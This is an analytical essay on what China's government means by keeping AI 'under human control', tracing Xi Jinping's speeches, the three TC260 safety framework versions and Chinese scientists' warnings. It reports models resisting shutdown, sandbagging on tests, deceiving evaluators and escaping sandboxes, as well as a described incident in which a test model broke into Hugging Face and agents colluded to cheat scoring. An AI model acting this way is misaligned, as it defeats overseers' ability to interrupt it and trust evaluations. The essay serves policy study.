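# What China's government means by keeping AI under human control, and what purpose the position serves

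## Who speaks for China on AI, and the words they use

The Chinese government holds that artificial intelligence (AI) must always remain under human control. Xi Jinping, who is general secretary of the Communist Party, president, and chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces, proposed this to other countries at a forum in Beijing in October 2023, as part of the Global AI Governance Initiative. He repeated it in July 2026 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly gathering of officials, companies and researchers in Shanghai. Diplomats, regulators, Party journals and scholars use the phrase too. Chinese officials sometimes mean that machines must not escape their makers, which is what the phrase suggests to foreigners. But they also speak of control when they mean that a person should take the final decision, that a chatbot should keep within the state's political limits,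 that China should be able to build its own chips, or that an officer should approve an attack.

To tell these meanings apart, readers need to know who is writing, a few Chinese words and four technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, Zhong Yan, 2026), a comment on a Party website, points out that an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a sequence its designers never imagined. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. Chinese developers promote such models partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing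 for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) explains that alignment can fail without the system being malicious, through an incomplete goal, weak constraints and an unforeseen strategy that happens to work.

### Which texts carry most weight

| Kind of text, from most to least authoritative | Who writes it | What it can show |
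|---|---|---|
| Speeches by Xi Jinping | Drafters at the Party centre | The line that all other bodies must follow, seldom with any detail |
| Summaries of Politburo study sessions | Xinhua, the state news agency | What the leaders want officials and industry to hear |
| Laws and ministry rules | The legislature, the cabinet, the ministries | What companies must do |
| Standards and voluntary frameworks | Technical committees and regulators | Which risks regulators recognise, and the remedies they favour |
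| Essays in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal | Party writers, often under pen names | How the Party explains its line to its own officials |
| Foreign Ministry and UN statements | Diplomats | What China asks of other states |
| Articles and interviews by state-linked scholars | Universities and think tanks | What people near the government may say in public |

This order reflects political authority, and the order of legal force is different. Regulators can penalize a company for breaking a ministry rule, but they can't fine it for ignoring a speech. Because officials write the rules to carry out the speeches, the speeches are the better guide to where policy is heading, and the rules are the better guide to what a company must do today.

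Anonymous drafters write the major speeches and policy documents, according to the editors' introduction to Zhao's *Ghostwriters of Reform*, which presents the recollections of a man who did that work for four decades. Drafters rely on fixed formulas, or *tifa* (提法). RAND, an American research organisation, notes that Party media repeat a *tifa* word for word because leaders claim that any rephrasing would change the political judgement it expresses. The demand that AI stay "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) looks like such a formula. Zhong Yan copied Xi's sentence a week after the July speech, and a *Qiushi* essayist copied it again in November. This repetition is good evidence that the line is in force, but to learn what it means, one has to look at the words each writer puts around it.

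Full texts of Xi's remarks on AI are rare. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists run from Stanford, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies observes that his richest earlier speeches on AI came from Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. The July speech is available both in full and in summary, and comparing the two shows how much a summary can omit. The full text, Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, includes a sentence about measures to prevent loss of control. The same-day official account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits that sentence and another in which Xi called for AI to be a trusted tool for humanity. Someone who read only the account would have concluded that Xi never raised the danger, so the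 absence of a topic from a study-session summary is weak evidence that he didn't discuss it.

The Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, holds a study session roughly every six weeks, where it hears an outside expert and then a speech by Xi. The session on 25 April 2025 was the second on AI, after one in October 2018, and the expert was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. These details come from the translator's notes in the English translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes that experts use these sessions to inform the leaders, and Xi uses them to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy.

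Binding law in China is ranked by who issues it. The National People's Congress and its standing committee pass laws, the State Council (the cabinet) issues regulations that rank below them, and ministries write rules that rank below those. Much of China's AI regulation is at the lowest level, including the rules for generative AI services that took effect in August 2023.

Some national standards are compulsory, but most are recommendations. The AI Safety Governance Framework lists risks and gives advice, and a company that disregards it breaks no law. A standards committee, TC260, published the first edition in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) found that the second edition went further on open-source models and catastrophic risks. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the third edition, from September 2026, contains a warning that AI has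 shown a self-accelerating trend which could exceed human control. Frameworks like this are useful evidence of what regulators worry about before they are ready to make binding rules.

It is harder to know how much weight to give *Qiushi*. On 16 November 2026 the journal printed *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint and that AI might threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, and adds that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay itself gives reason for caution, because Qing Yuan devotes far more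 space to the gap between rich and poor countries, slow negotiations and foreign export controls, and nowhere asks developers to slow down.

The byline "Qing Yuan" may be a pen name. Party bodies use pen names that sound like abbreviations of their own titles or slogans, and *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names* (Gitter and Fang, 2018) argues that commentary under such names conveys the Party's views accurately. *Pseudonyms With Chinese Characteristics* (Gitter, 2017) records "Guo Ping" as a pen name for the internet regulator. "Zhong Caiwen" is a joint pen name of the Central Propaganda Department and the Party's commission on finance and the economy, according to *The Repetition Complex* (China Media Project, 2025). *Qiushi* gives no affiliation for Qing Yuan, so we can only guess whether an office is behind the name, and which one.

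The journal also needs to be distinguished from its website, since Zhong Yan's comment appeared only online. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which the site ran on 27 November under a web column's byline, is the first part of Qing Yuan's essay. It looks like a new warning about frontier models, but counting it as a second statement would exaggerate the trend.

Foreign Ministry texts address other governments and do not bind Chinese companies. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* ranks above most of them because Xi claims it as his own proposal.

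The most influential scholars have close ties to government. Carnegie Endowment (June 2025) names three behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country abroad on these questions: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Other scholars often repeat official wording. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), a Fudan University report by Yao Xu and a team, builds its opening on the slogan of "equal emphasis on development and security". Yet scholars can also be blunter than officials. Tang Shiqi of Peking University told the Party newspaper that companies, not the decision-makers who rely on AI, hold the technology, and that the way it processes information is not entirely within human control (translated in Tracking People's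 Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*). Scientists' talks to purely Chinese audiences also deserve attention because, as Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues, they shape opinion at home regardless of what foreigners make of them.

### The offices behind the texts

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and AI services, and the AI Safety Governance Framework is published under its guidance. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace that Xi chairs, though China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the Central Propaganda Department. On either account, the agency that polices political speech online also oversees the official list of dangers from runaway AI, which partly explains why the two subjects share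 a vocabulary.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, approaches AI through industry and investment, but it also has a diplomatic role. Xinhua's *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026) reported that the NDRC's deputy head, Zhou Haibing, presented the conference to the press. Around the time of the conference, the NDRC issued a plan for AI cooperation with developing countries, and the CAC issued an initiative on governing AI agents. The Foreign Ministry negotiates at the United Nations and with Washington.

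The Ministry of State Security and the military are harder to follow from outside. The ministry, which is the civilian intelligence service, speaks to the public mainly through warnings about spying and leaks. Think tanks close to the security services offer more reasoned arguments, and one published a long study of what AI safety means for national security, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The military answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and its policy on AI weapons can't be inferred from the CAC's rules for companies. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese documents, lists a Politburo session of 30 July 2026 at which Xi linked the military's modernisation to stronger "political guidance".

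### Control, controllable, loss of control

*Human control* translates 人类控制. The first half means humankind, and does not single out users, engineers, executives or officials.

*Controllable*, 可控, is an older and broader word. Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, points out that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It is usually paired with another word. The standard pairing in Chinese policy is 安全可控, "secure and controllable", while 自主可控, "self-reliant and controllable", describes technology that China can make and run without foreign suppliers. In the Xinhua summary of April 2025, Xi called for a 自主可控 system of AI hardware and basic software, and some paragraphs later for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. The translator rendered 自主可控 as "autonomously controllable", which is faithful to the characters but could lead an English reader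 to picture software that governs itself, when Xi was talking about chips and other technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

*Loss of control* (失控) is the narrowest of the three terms and describes a situation in which an AI system acts outside effective human direction. Arcesati knows of no case before July 2026 in which Xi applied it to AI in particular, though he had raised it in January at a study session that CSIS lists under future industries. She doubts that the leadership shares foreign researchers' concern with alignment, but another pair of terms in the July speech, "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), makes her less certain. Inherent risks arise inside an AI system, while secondary risks follow from its use in society. Xi may have had flaws in the models themselves in mind when he named inherent risks.

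### One word for safety and security

English speakers use "safety" for protection against accidents and faults, and "security" for protection against attackers. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) notes that Chinese uses 安全 (*ānquán*) for both. A translator must therefore choose between the two English words each time, and the choice can create a difference that isn't in the original. China's officials have for years asked that AI be 安全, reliable and controllable. The English version of the 2023 initiative has "secure, reliable, controllable", the Georgetown translation of the 2025 summary has "safety, reliability, and controllability", and the official English of Xi's 2026 speech has "safe, secure and controllable". The Chinese wording barely changed, but someone comparing only the English versions might conclude that Beijing had moved from guarding against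 enemies to guarding against accidents.

The official 2026 English translation also leaves out a trade-off. Xi said that China gives development and 安全 (safety or security) equal weight (发展和安全并重), but in the translation China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

Context often shows whether 安全 means safety or security. 国家安全 is always national security. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper”* (2019) shows that the white paper begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking, so its subject includes what English speakers call safety, despite the word "Security" in its English title. But Chinese writers sometimes mean both. In an interview that Tracking People's Daily translated, Song Guoyou of Fudan University defines AI as 安全 when people actively prevent its risks to national security so that it does not threaten humanity.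 Song treats protecting national security and protecting humanity as one task, but a foreign negotiator may see them as separate and want to cooperate on only one.

The formula about human control has a similar gap, because Xi's Chinese sentence has no subject. The official translators supplied "we", while the 2023 initiative places the duty on "R&D entities", the organisations that develop AI. Neither version specifies whether the person in control is the user, the company, the regulator or the Party, or whether the thing under control is a model's behaviour, its political content, its supply chain or a weapon. Every text that contains the phrase therefore raises the questions of which humans are to control what, and for what purpose.

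## Xi Jinping's statements that AI must stay under human control

Xi has used the full phrase before foreign audiences twice, in October 2023 and in July 2026. Between those dates he spoke about AI to the Politburo and to Chinese scientists. In the published versions of those speeches, he asked for "controllable" technology and warned of technology running out of control, but he didn't use the full phrase.

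### The 2023 initiative

The text of the Global AI Governance Initiative published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has a preamble and eleven proposals. It says that countries should respect each other's sovereignty and obey local law when they supply AI products abroad. It says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have an equal right to develop AI, and that none should form exclusive groups to hold others back. Other proposals cover the usual subjects of technology regulation, such as privacy, discrimination, ethical review and tests graded by level of risk. The initiative also calls for developing countries to have more say, and supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

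The clause on human control is in the fifth proposal, on testing. Under it, "R&D entities" should make AI more explainable and predictable, improve the accuracy of their data, ensure that AI always remains under human control, and build technology that can be reviewed, monitored and traced.

These neighbouring demands give the clause a technical meaning. Developers who can't explain or predict a system will struggle to control it, and a traceable record helps them find out why it went wrong. Laboratories and companies must keep the systems they build under control, but the clause leaves open which human exercises that control. It could be an engineer at the company or, since somebody has to do the reviewing and monitoring, an outside inspector.

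The initiative also covers political content, supply chains and weapons, but in separate proposals with different wording. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order", or disrupt the global AI supply chain. It asks all countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" toward military AI, but does not require that a person approve an attack. Human control in the 2023 initiative is therefore a design requirement for developers, and does not extend to censorship or weapons.

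### What Xi told audiences at home

Xinhua's report on the April 2025 Politburo session was mostly about industry: chips, basic software, data, finance and training. Of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech, only the fifth dealt with risk. In it, Xi called AI's opportunities and risks unprecedented and asked for faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical norms. He also wanted systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. These tasks fell to the leaders in the room and the officials below them. In Xinhua's summary, Xi didn't say who should control the AI.

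The session of 30 January 2026 was about "future industries". The official summary, available in both languages in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), records only that Xi asked officials to "guard against related risks". Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published the speech four months later, in an issue that Xinhua's *Xi's article on developing future industries to be published* (2026) announced for 1 June. In that text, Xi specified the risks as technology running out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and the abuse of data, and wanted the same three systems of monitoring, warning and response to deal with them in advance.

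In January Xi was speaking about a group of technologies, including quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied intelligence, which means AI in robots and other machines. A technology out of control could therefore be a robot or an engineered microbe. This is why Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum on the Shanghai speech, dates Xi's first known warning about AI in particular to July rather than January. The distinction is fair but narrow, because embodied intelligence was on the January list. The word "known" also matters given the four-month delay, since Xi may have said similar things in speeches that the Party hasn't published.

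The January text is also clearer about who is in charge. Just before the sentence on risks, Xi told officials to strengthen the "centralised and unified leadership" of the Party centre, and to improve coordination among ministries and between Beijing and the provinces. He said he didn't want several departments issuing separate orders. The Party would therefore direct the system that monitors for runaway technology, which is a weaker claim than that the Party must itself control each machine.

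On 8 July 2026 Xi addressed about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing. According to the full text in Hubei Daily (2026), the last of his six points was about ethics and security, and he said that AI and other frontier technologies were increasingly showing a "double-edged sword" effect. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), a note from a China policy consultancy, describes his tone as changing from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), omits the "double-edged sword" remark but keeps the milder call for "security and controllability".

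The English report also omits a passage that bears on the purpose of China's position. Xi said that China should participate deeply in the global governance of science and technology, publicise its own proposals widely, and increase its influence and "discourse power" (话语权, or say) in making international rules. He said this under the same heading as the dangers of AI, nine days before he asked other countries to keep AI under human control. Xi plainly had China's influence in mind as well as the danger. This doesn't prove that the fear is a pretext, because a government can fear a danger and also want to write the rules about it.

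### The Shanghai speech

Xi (2026) began *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* with questions he said humanity must face, including how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think and how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions. He then made four proposals to "all countries", the second of which was about risk.

Under that proposal, which is only a few sentences long, AI should be a trusted tool for humanity, and countries should take its potential inherent and secondary risks seriously. They should work on laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and malicious use and to ensure that AI always stays under human control. They should also jointly oppose the stretching of "national security" in AI and any country that puts its own security above that of others.

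On the same day, Chinese state bodies issued the full text of the speech, the Foreign Ministry's account of it, and a short Xinhua news report, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

| Passage | Xi, Chinese text | Xi, official English text | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Xinhua, short report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a trusted tool | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
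| Inherent and secondary risks | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
| The four means | "Promote building" them (推动构建) | "Put in place" | "Put in place" | Absent |
| AI always under human control | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Against overstretching national security | Next sentence, opening "at the same time" (同时) | Next sentence, opening "in the meantime" | Next sentence, no linking words | Same sentence as human control |
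| Measures against loss of control | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |

The ministry's omissions look like ordinary shortening, since its staff also cut a comparison of AI to a fast horse, a warning about the uniqueness of national cultures, and almost all of the closing passage, where loss of control came up. The short report distorts the speech more, because it omits the four means that came between human control and national security. Someone who read only that version might think human control was the introduction to a complaint about other countries' security policies.

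The translation also changes how much Xi was asking for. In Chinese he asked countries to "promote building" the four means, which commits them to a process, while "put in place" suggests a finished result. In the closing passage, he used a "the more ... the more" construction (越是……越要) to say that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge the degree of regulation and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. The translators wrote that AI is advancing "at a staggering speed" and listed the duties separately, which loses the link between the pace of AI and the strength of the precautions. Xi wanted governance to keep up with rapid progress and did not suggest slowing AI down.

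Xi didn't define the four means, but their ordinary meanings form a sequence. Laws set duties in advance, monitoring tracks systems while they run, early warning alerts people to signs of trouble, and emergency response is what people do once something has gone wrong. None of these requires a developer to stop work on a dangerous system, although an emergency response could include switching one off.

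It is also unclear what the authorities would monitor. They might test whether models deceive their operators, or watch what users ask and what chatbots answer. Xi had already prescribed monitoring, warning and response for AI in general in April 2025, for all future industries in January, and for science as a whole on 8 July. These steps are therefore a general method of managing technology rather than a plan for AI that escapes its operators. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, expects the speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese providers may release. If she is right, regulators will gain practical control before users do.

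Xi gave no examples of inherent or secondary risks. Both a model that evades its operators and one that gives wrong or biased answers would be inherent risks, so the term doesn't show which faults worried him.

*China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, an Associated Press report by Ng and Chan, connects Xi's sentence on national security to the American-led restrictions that keep advanced technology from China. Xi had just asked every country to strengthen its control over AI, but here he objected to one of the main reasons governments give for controlling it. He did not say how to tell a justified security measure from an overstretched one.

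### Whether safety has moved up the agenda

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, believes that Xi's priorities have shifted in a subtle but meaningful way. She notes in the same DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI, or mention it briefly among other governance topics. In Shanghai, Xi gave inherent and secondary risks a prominent place, and he had spoken about AI safety at more length than usual on 8 July.

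Lu attributes the shift to the progress of Chinese AI. While Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are close to the frontier, a government that wants to lead has to engage with other countries' worries. Lu points to the 2025 Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state urged the United Nations to set binding limits. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

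The order of topics is weak support for her view. Risk came second of four points in Shanghai, but a high place is unsurprising at a conference on AI governance. Governance and risk came last of five points in the January speech and last of six on 8 July. The change in wording is better evidence. In April 2025, according to the summary, Xi spoke of "risks and challenges" in general, while in Shanghai, in a speech devoted to AI, he asked for measures against loss of control.

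Arcesati, who doubts whether China's leaders worry about alignment, is more cautious about interpreting those words. In her reading, the leaders imagine people and intelligent machines working closely together, and they regard firm human control as a precondition for this. She also cites an essay, published in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech, which suggests that human control has the still wider meaning of preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. She considers it important to watch whether Xi's signal leads to more technical research on safety or tighter control of the industry.

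### Which humans?

Xi uses 人类 (humankind) as broadly in the rest of the Shanghai speech as he does in the sentence about control. He contrasts people with machines, never one group of people with another. He says that 人类 must live with machines that begin to think, that AI should be a tool of 人类, and that the wisdom of 人类, together with "international consensus", should guide AI's development.

He does indicate who must act. The initiative made developers responsible for control, but in Shanghai Xi addressed his proposals to countries, and the means he listed include laws and emergency systems that only governments can provide. These positions are compatible, since a government can legally require companies to maintain control, but the Shanghai proposals give the state a role that the 2023 control clause did not mention.

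Xi's choice of words also varies with his audience. He demanded human control in Shanghai, where foreign leaders were present, without mentioning the Party. When he spoke to Chinese officials and scientists in January and on 8 July, he demanded the unified leadership of the Party centre and did not mention human control. Two facts suggest that "human control" is not simply a term for Party leadership meant for foreigners. Xi also demanded Party leadership over hydrogen and quantum technology, so that demand isn't specific to AI, and Party writers have since repeated the human control sentence to readers at home. Xi may still see no difference between the two, on the view that the Party acts for the people, but he doesn't say so in any of these texts.

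The wording also leaves open how much control is enough and who should have it. Although "always" (始终) sounds absolute, Xi did not say whether a person must approve each step an AI system takes or need only be able to stop it, or whether a company may release a system it can't fully control. If a customer tells an AI agent to continue a task and a regulator orders it to stop, the agent is under human control whichever of them it obeys, and Xi did not say whose order should prevail.

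## Loss of control: the danger of AI systems escaping human direction

In a loss of control (失控), the people responsible for an AI system cannot readily regain control of it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a severe case in which an AI evades its creators' control and acquires resources on its own to copy itself and amass power.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's records. If it misread a file name, this is a malfunction, and staff can restore the records and fix the fault. If an employee told it to destroy evidence, this is misuse, because the agent did what a person wanted. If an intruder planted the command, this is a cyberattack. It is a loss of control only if the agent itself chose the deletion as a way to reach its goal and then got around the people who tried to stop it.

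Loss of control can be partial or full. *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, a commentary in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says control is fully lost when a system is beyond effective human control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The danger depends on what the system can do, whether it tends to act against people's wishes, and how much access its surroundings give it. The commentary applies this to an incident in July 2026, when an AI that OpenAI was testing got past its isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Investigators found that the agents had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel and worked together on ways to cheat the scoring program. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen the attack, but the company could still isolate the model and pause some of its training, so this was not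 a full loss of control.

Chinese regulators also use 失控 ("loss of control") more loosely. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from the standards committee TC260, lists loss of control alongside interruptions and poor performance among the problems that improper use or an outside attack could cause in systems such as self-driving cars. The 2025 version applies the term to the risk that terrorists will obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Counting uses of the word would therefore overstate how often regulators worry about AI escaping its operators' control.

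### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | A future AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | An unexpected "leap" in intelligence comes first | AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend", and some models deceive testers or resist shutdown |
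| Principle on loss of control | None | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same, with Xi's July 2026 wording added |
| Remedies that bear on it | Explainable models, filtered training data, checked outputs | Circuit breakers, one-click control, final decisions by people | Monitoring, warning and emergency response; self-assessment by companies, outside checks, official spot checks |

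In 2024 TC260 listed loss of control as the last of 26 risks, under ethics. It listed the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks separately, so the drafters did not confuse these with an AI acting for itself. In the committee's English text, AI might acquire external resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". The entry's heading places all of this "in the future". The Chinese text may be more tentative, since a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times renders it as something that "could not be ruled out".

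Engineers can test for some of the abilities in this scenario, such as whether a model can copy its own files to another server, but there is no accepted test for self-awareness. A system would not need self-awareness to copy itself. The remedies were also vague. For ethical risks, TC260 began with filtering training data and verifying outputs, which would do little against a system that was already gathering resources.

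The government drafted the second version with research organisations and leading companies and released it on 15 September 2025, according to the state newspaper article *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). The drafters added a possible first step to the scenario, in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It might then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. If abilities grow gradually, regulators can test each new model and tighten the rules as they go, but after a sudden leap a system could have abilities that nobody had thought to test.

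The framework also includes "preventing loss of control" (防范失控) in a new governance principle. In a commentary for the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance because the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang described the framework as guarding national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. He treats these as one bottom line, though a foreign researcher might share only the concern about human survival.

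The remedies also became more concrete. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) cites an appendix in which the drafters ask for a "human control system" at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the drafters recommend circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes wrong, and "one-click control", which lets an operator intervene at once.

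Such switches suit a model that runs on its developer's own servers. They are much less useful for the open-weight models that Chinese companies promote, because a developer can't switch off a copy that somebody else has downloaded. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) acknowledges part of the problem, saying that users may remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open-source models and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their makers design the safety mechanisms alone and outsiders can do little to check them.

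#### What changed in version 3.0

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of National Cybersecurity Awareness Week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC among the bodies that prepared it. TC260 published an English translation, as it had for the first two versions. A columnist in The Korea Times took the new translation as a sign that Beijing was writing for Western readers, but Sheehan and Singer judged the second version to be mainly a guide for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers.

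In the preface, the drafters state as fact that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation faster. This would leave people less time to check each generation before the next arrived. The drafters are more cautious about the outcome, writing that whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control is a question that needs attention and vigilance (需要予以关注和警惕).

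More significantly, the drafters now describe things models have already done. Under "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期), they warn that a model may break rules to complete a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. They cite industry reports of three kinds of behaviour. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after users ordered them to shut down. Some recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of their test environments into real systems to improve their scores.

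TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens both people's ability to interrupt AI and the validity of safety tests. The second threat affects the committee's own remedies, which rely heavily on testing. A regulator who approves a model because it did badly on a dangerous task needs to know that it didn't do badly on purpose.

TC260 has also moved the boundary between cyberattack and loss of control. In 2024 it treated cyberattacks as something that people do with AI. Version 3.0 keeps that danger but adds an agent that is given a legitimate task, forms the intention to attack by itself and then does so. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had given a similar warning on 1 September, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, calling for particular vigilance towards frontier models that escape test environments and attack real production systems.

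The principle of preventing loss of control clearly draws on Xi's Shanghai speech. TC260 now repeats his four means (laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response) and his demand that AI always remain under human control. Before these, it adds a sentence about agents whose behaviour runs out of control, which applies Xi's formula to a technical problem he did not name. But TC260 also kept his reference to abuse and malicious use, so "human control" in this principle still covers what people do with AI.

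Officials describe remedies that combine technical tools and management. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies says companies should assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Testing should continue as the technology changes. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, admits that much of this is missing and that China still needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safety guardrails.

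Version 3.0 also has an appendix on managing agents. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, the appendix recommends that operators give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and revoke its credentials when they retire it. These ordinary security practices would limit the damage a misbehaving agent could do, even if nobody understood why it misbehaved.

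None of the three versions is a plan for slowing AI down. In version 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the first priority (第一要务) and risk prevention the starting point and ultimate goal of governance. It promotes regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies can make and correct mistakes. It also asks for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks, but doesn't set a capability level at which a developer would have to stop.

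### The November essay in the Party's journal

Two months later, *Qiushi*, which explains the Party's line to its officials, printed Qing Yuan's essay warning about models escaping human constraint and about human survival. TC260 had already given similar warnings to engineers and regulators. It had described models that resist shutdown, and had included threats to "human survival and development" among the risks that require prompt action.

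Matt Sheehan's assessment that this was the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet therefore depends as much on the outlet as on the wording. An essay in a theory journal does not bind companies, but it makes the subject easier for officials to raise, because they can now cite *Qiushi* instead of a foreign laboratory when they warn about runaway AI.

### Scientists' warnings and the safety association

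Chinese scientists gave these warnings earlier, and often more bluntly. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many of them. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to coordinate on the dangers of advanced AI. It selected statements that suggest China is willing to do so, so the quotations are useful but not a representative sample of Chinese opinion.

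Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He said that nobody had given a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, any practical reason to protect humankind. In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, warned in June 2025 that large models will deceive people once the models are intelligent enough, and spoke of "existential risks".

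Xue Lan, who studies public policy, is less dramatic in MIRI's collection, where he complains that international agreements on AI are fragmented. His clearest statement on control is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article he co-wrote with Yao and others. It includes "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the dangers of general-purpose AI that pursues goals on its own.

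Some of these positions go well beyond state policy. Zeng signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments, while the government still puts innovation first. Other warnings came before similar official language. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, reports that Zheng Nanning warned at the 2025 Shanghai conference that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. TC260 put self-improvement in its preface about a year later. Zheng's April 2025 lecture to the Politburo isn't public, so we don't know whether he gave the leaders the same warning. TC260's drafters could also have taken the idea from foreign laboratories, which were discussing it widely by 2026.

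The scientists' main joint platform is the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to AI Safety in China, leading Chinese institutions launched it at the French AI summit in early 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to bodies abroad. Several governments had by then set up AI safety institutes, which needed someone in China to talk to. MIRI names Zeng, Xue and Yao among the association's leaders.

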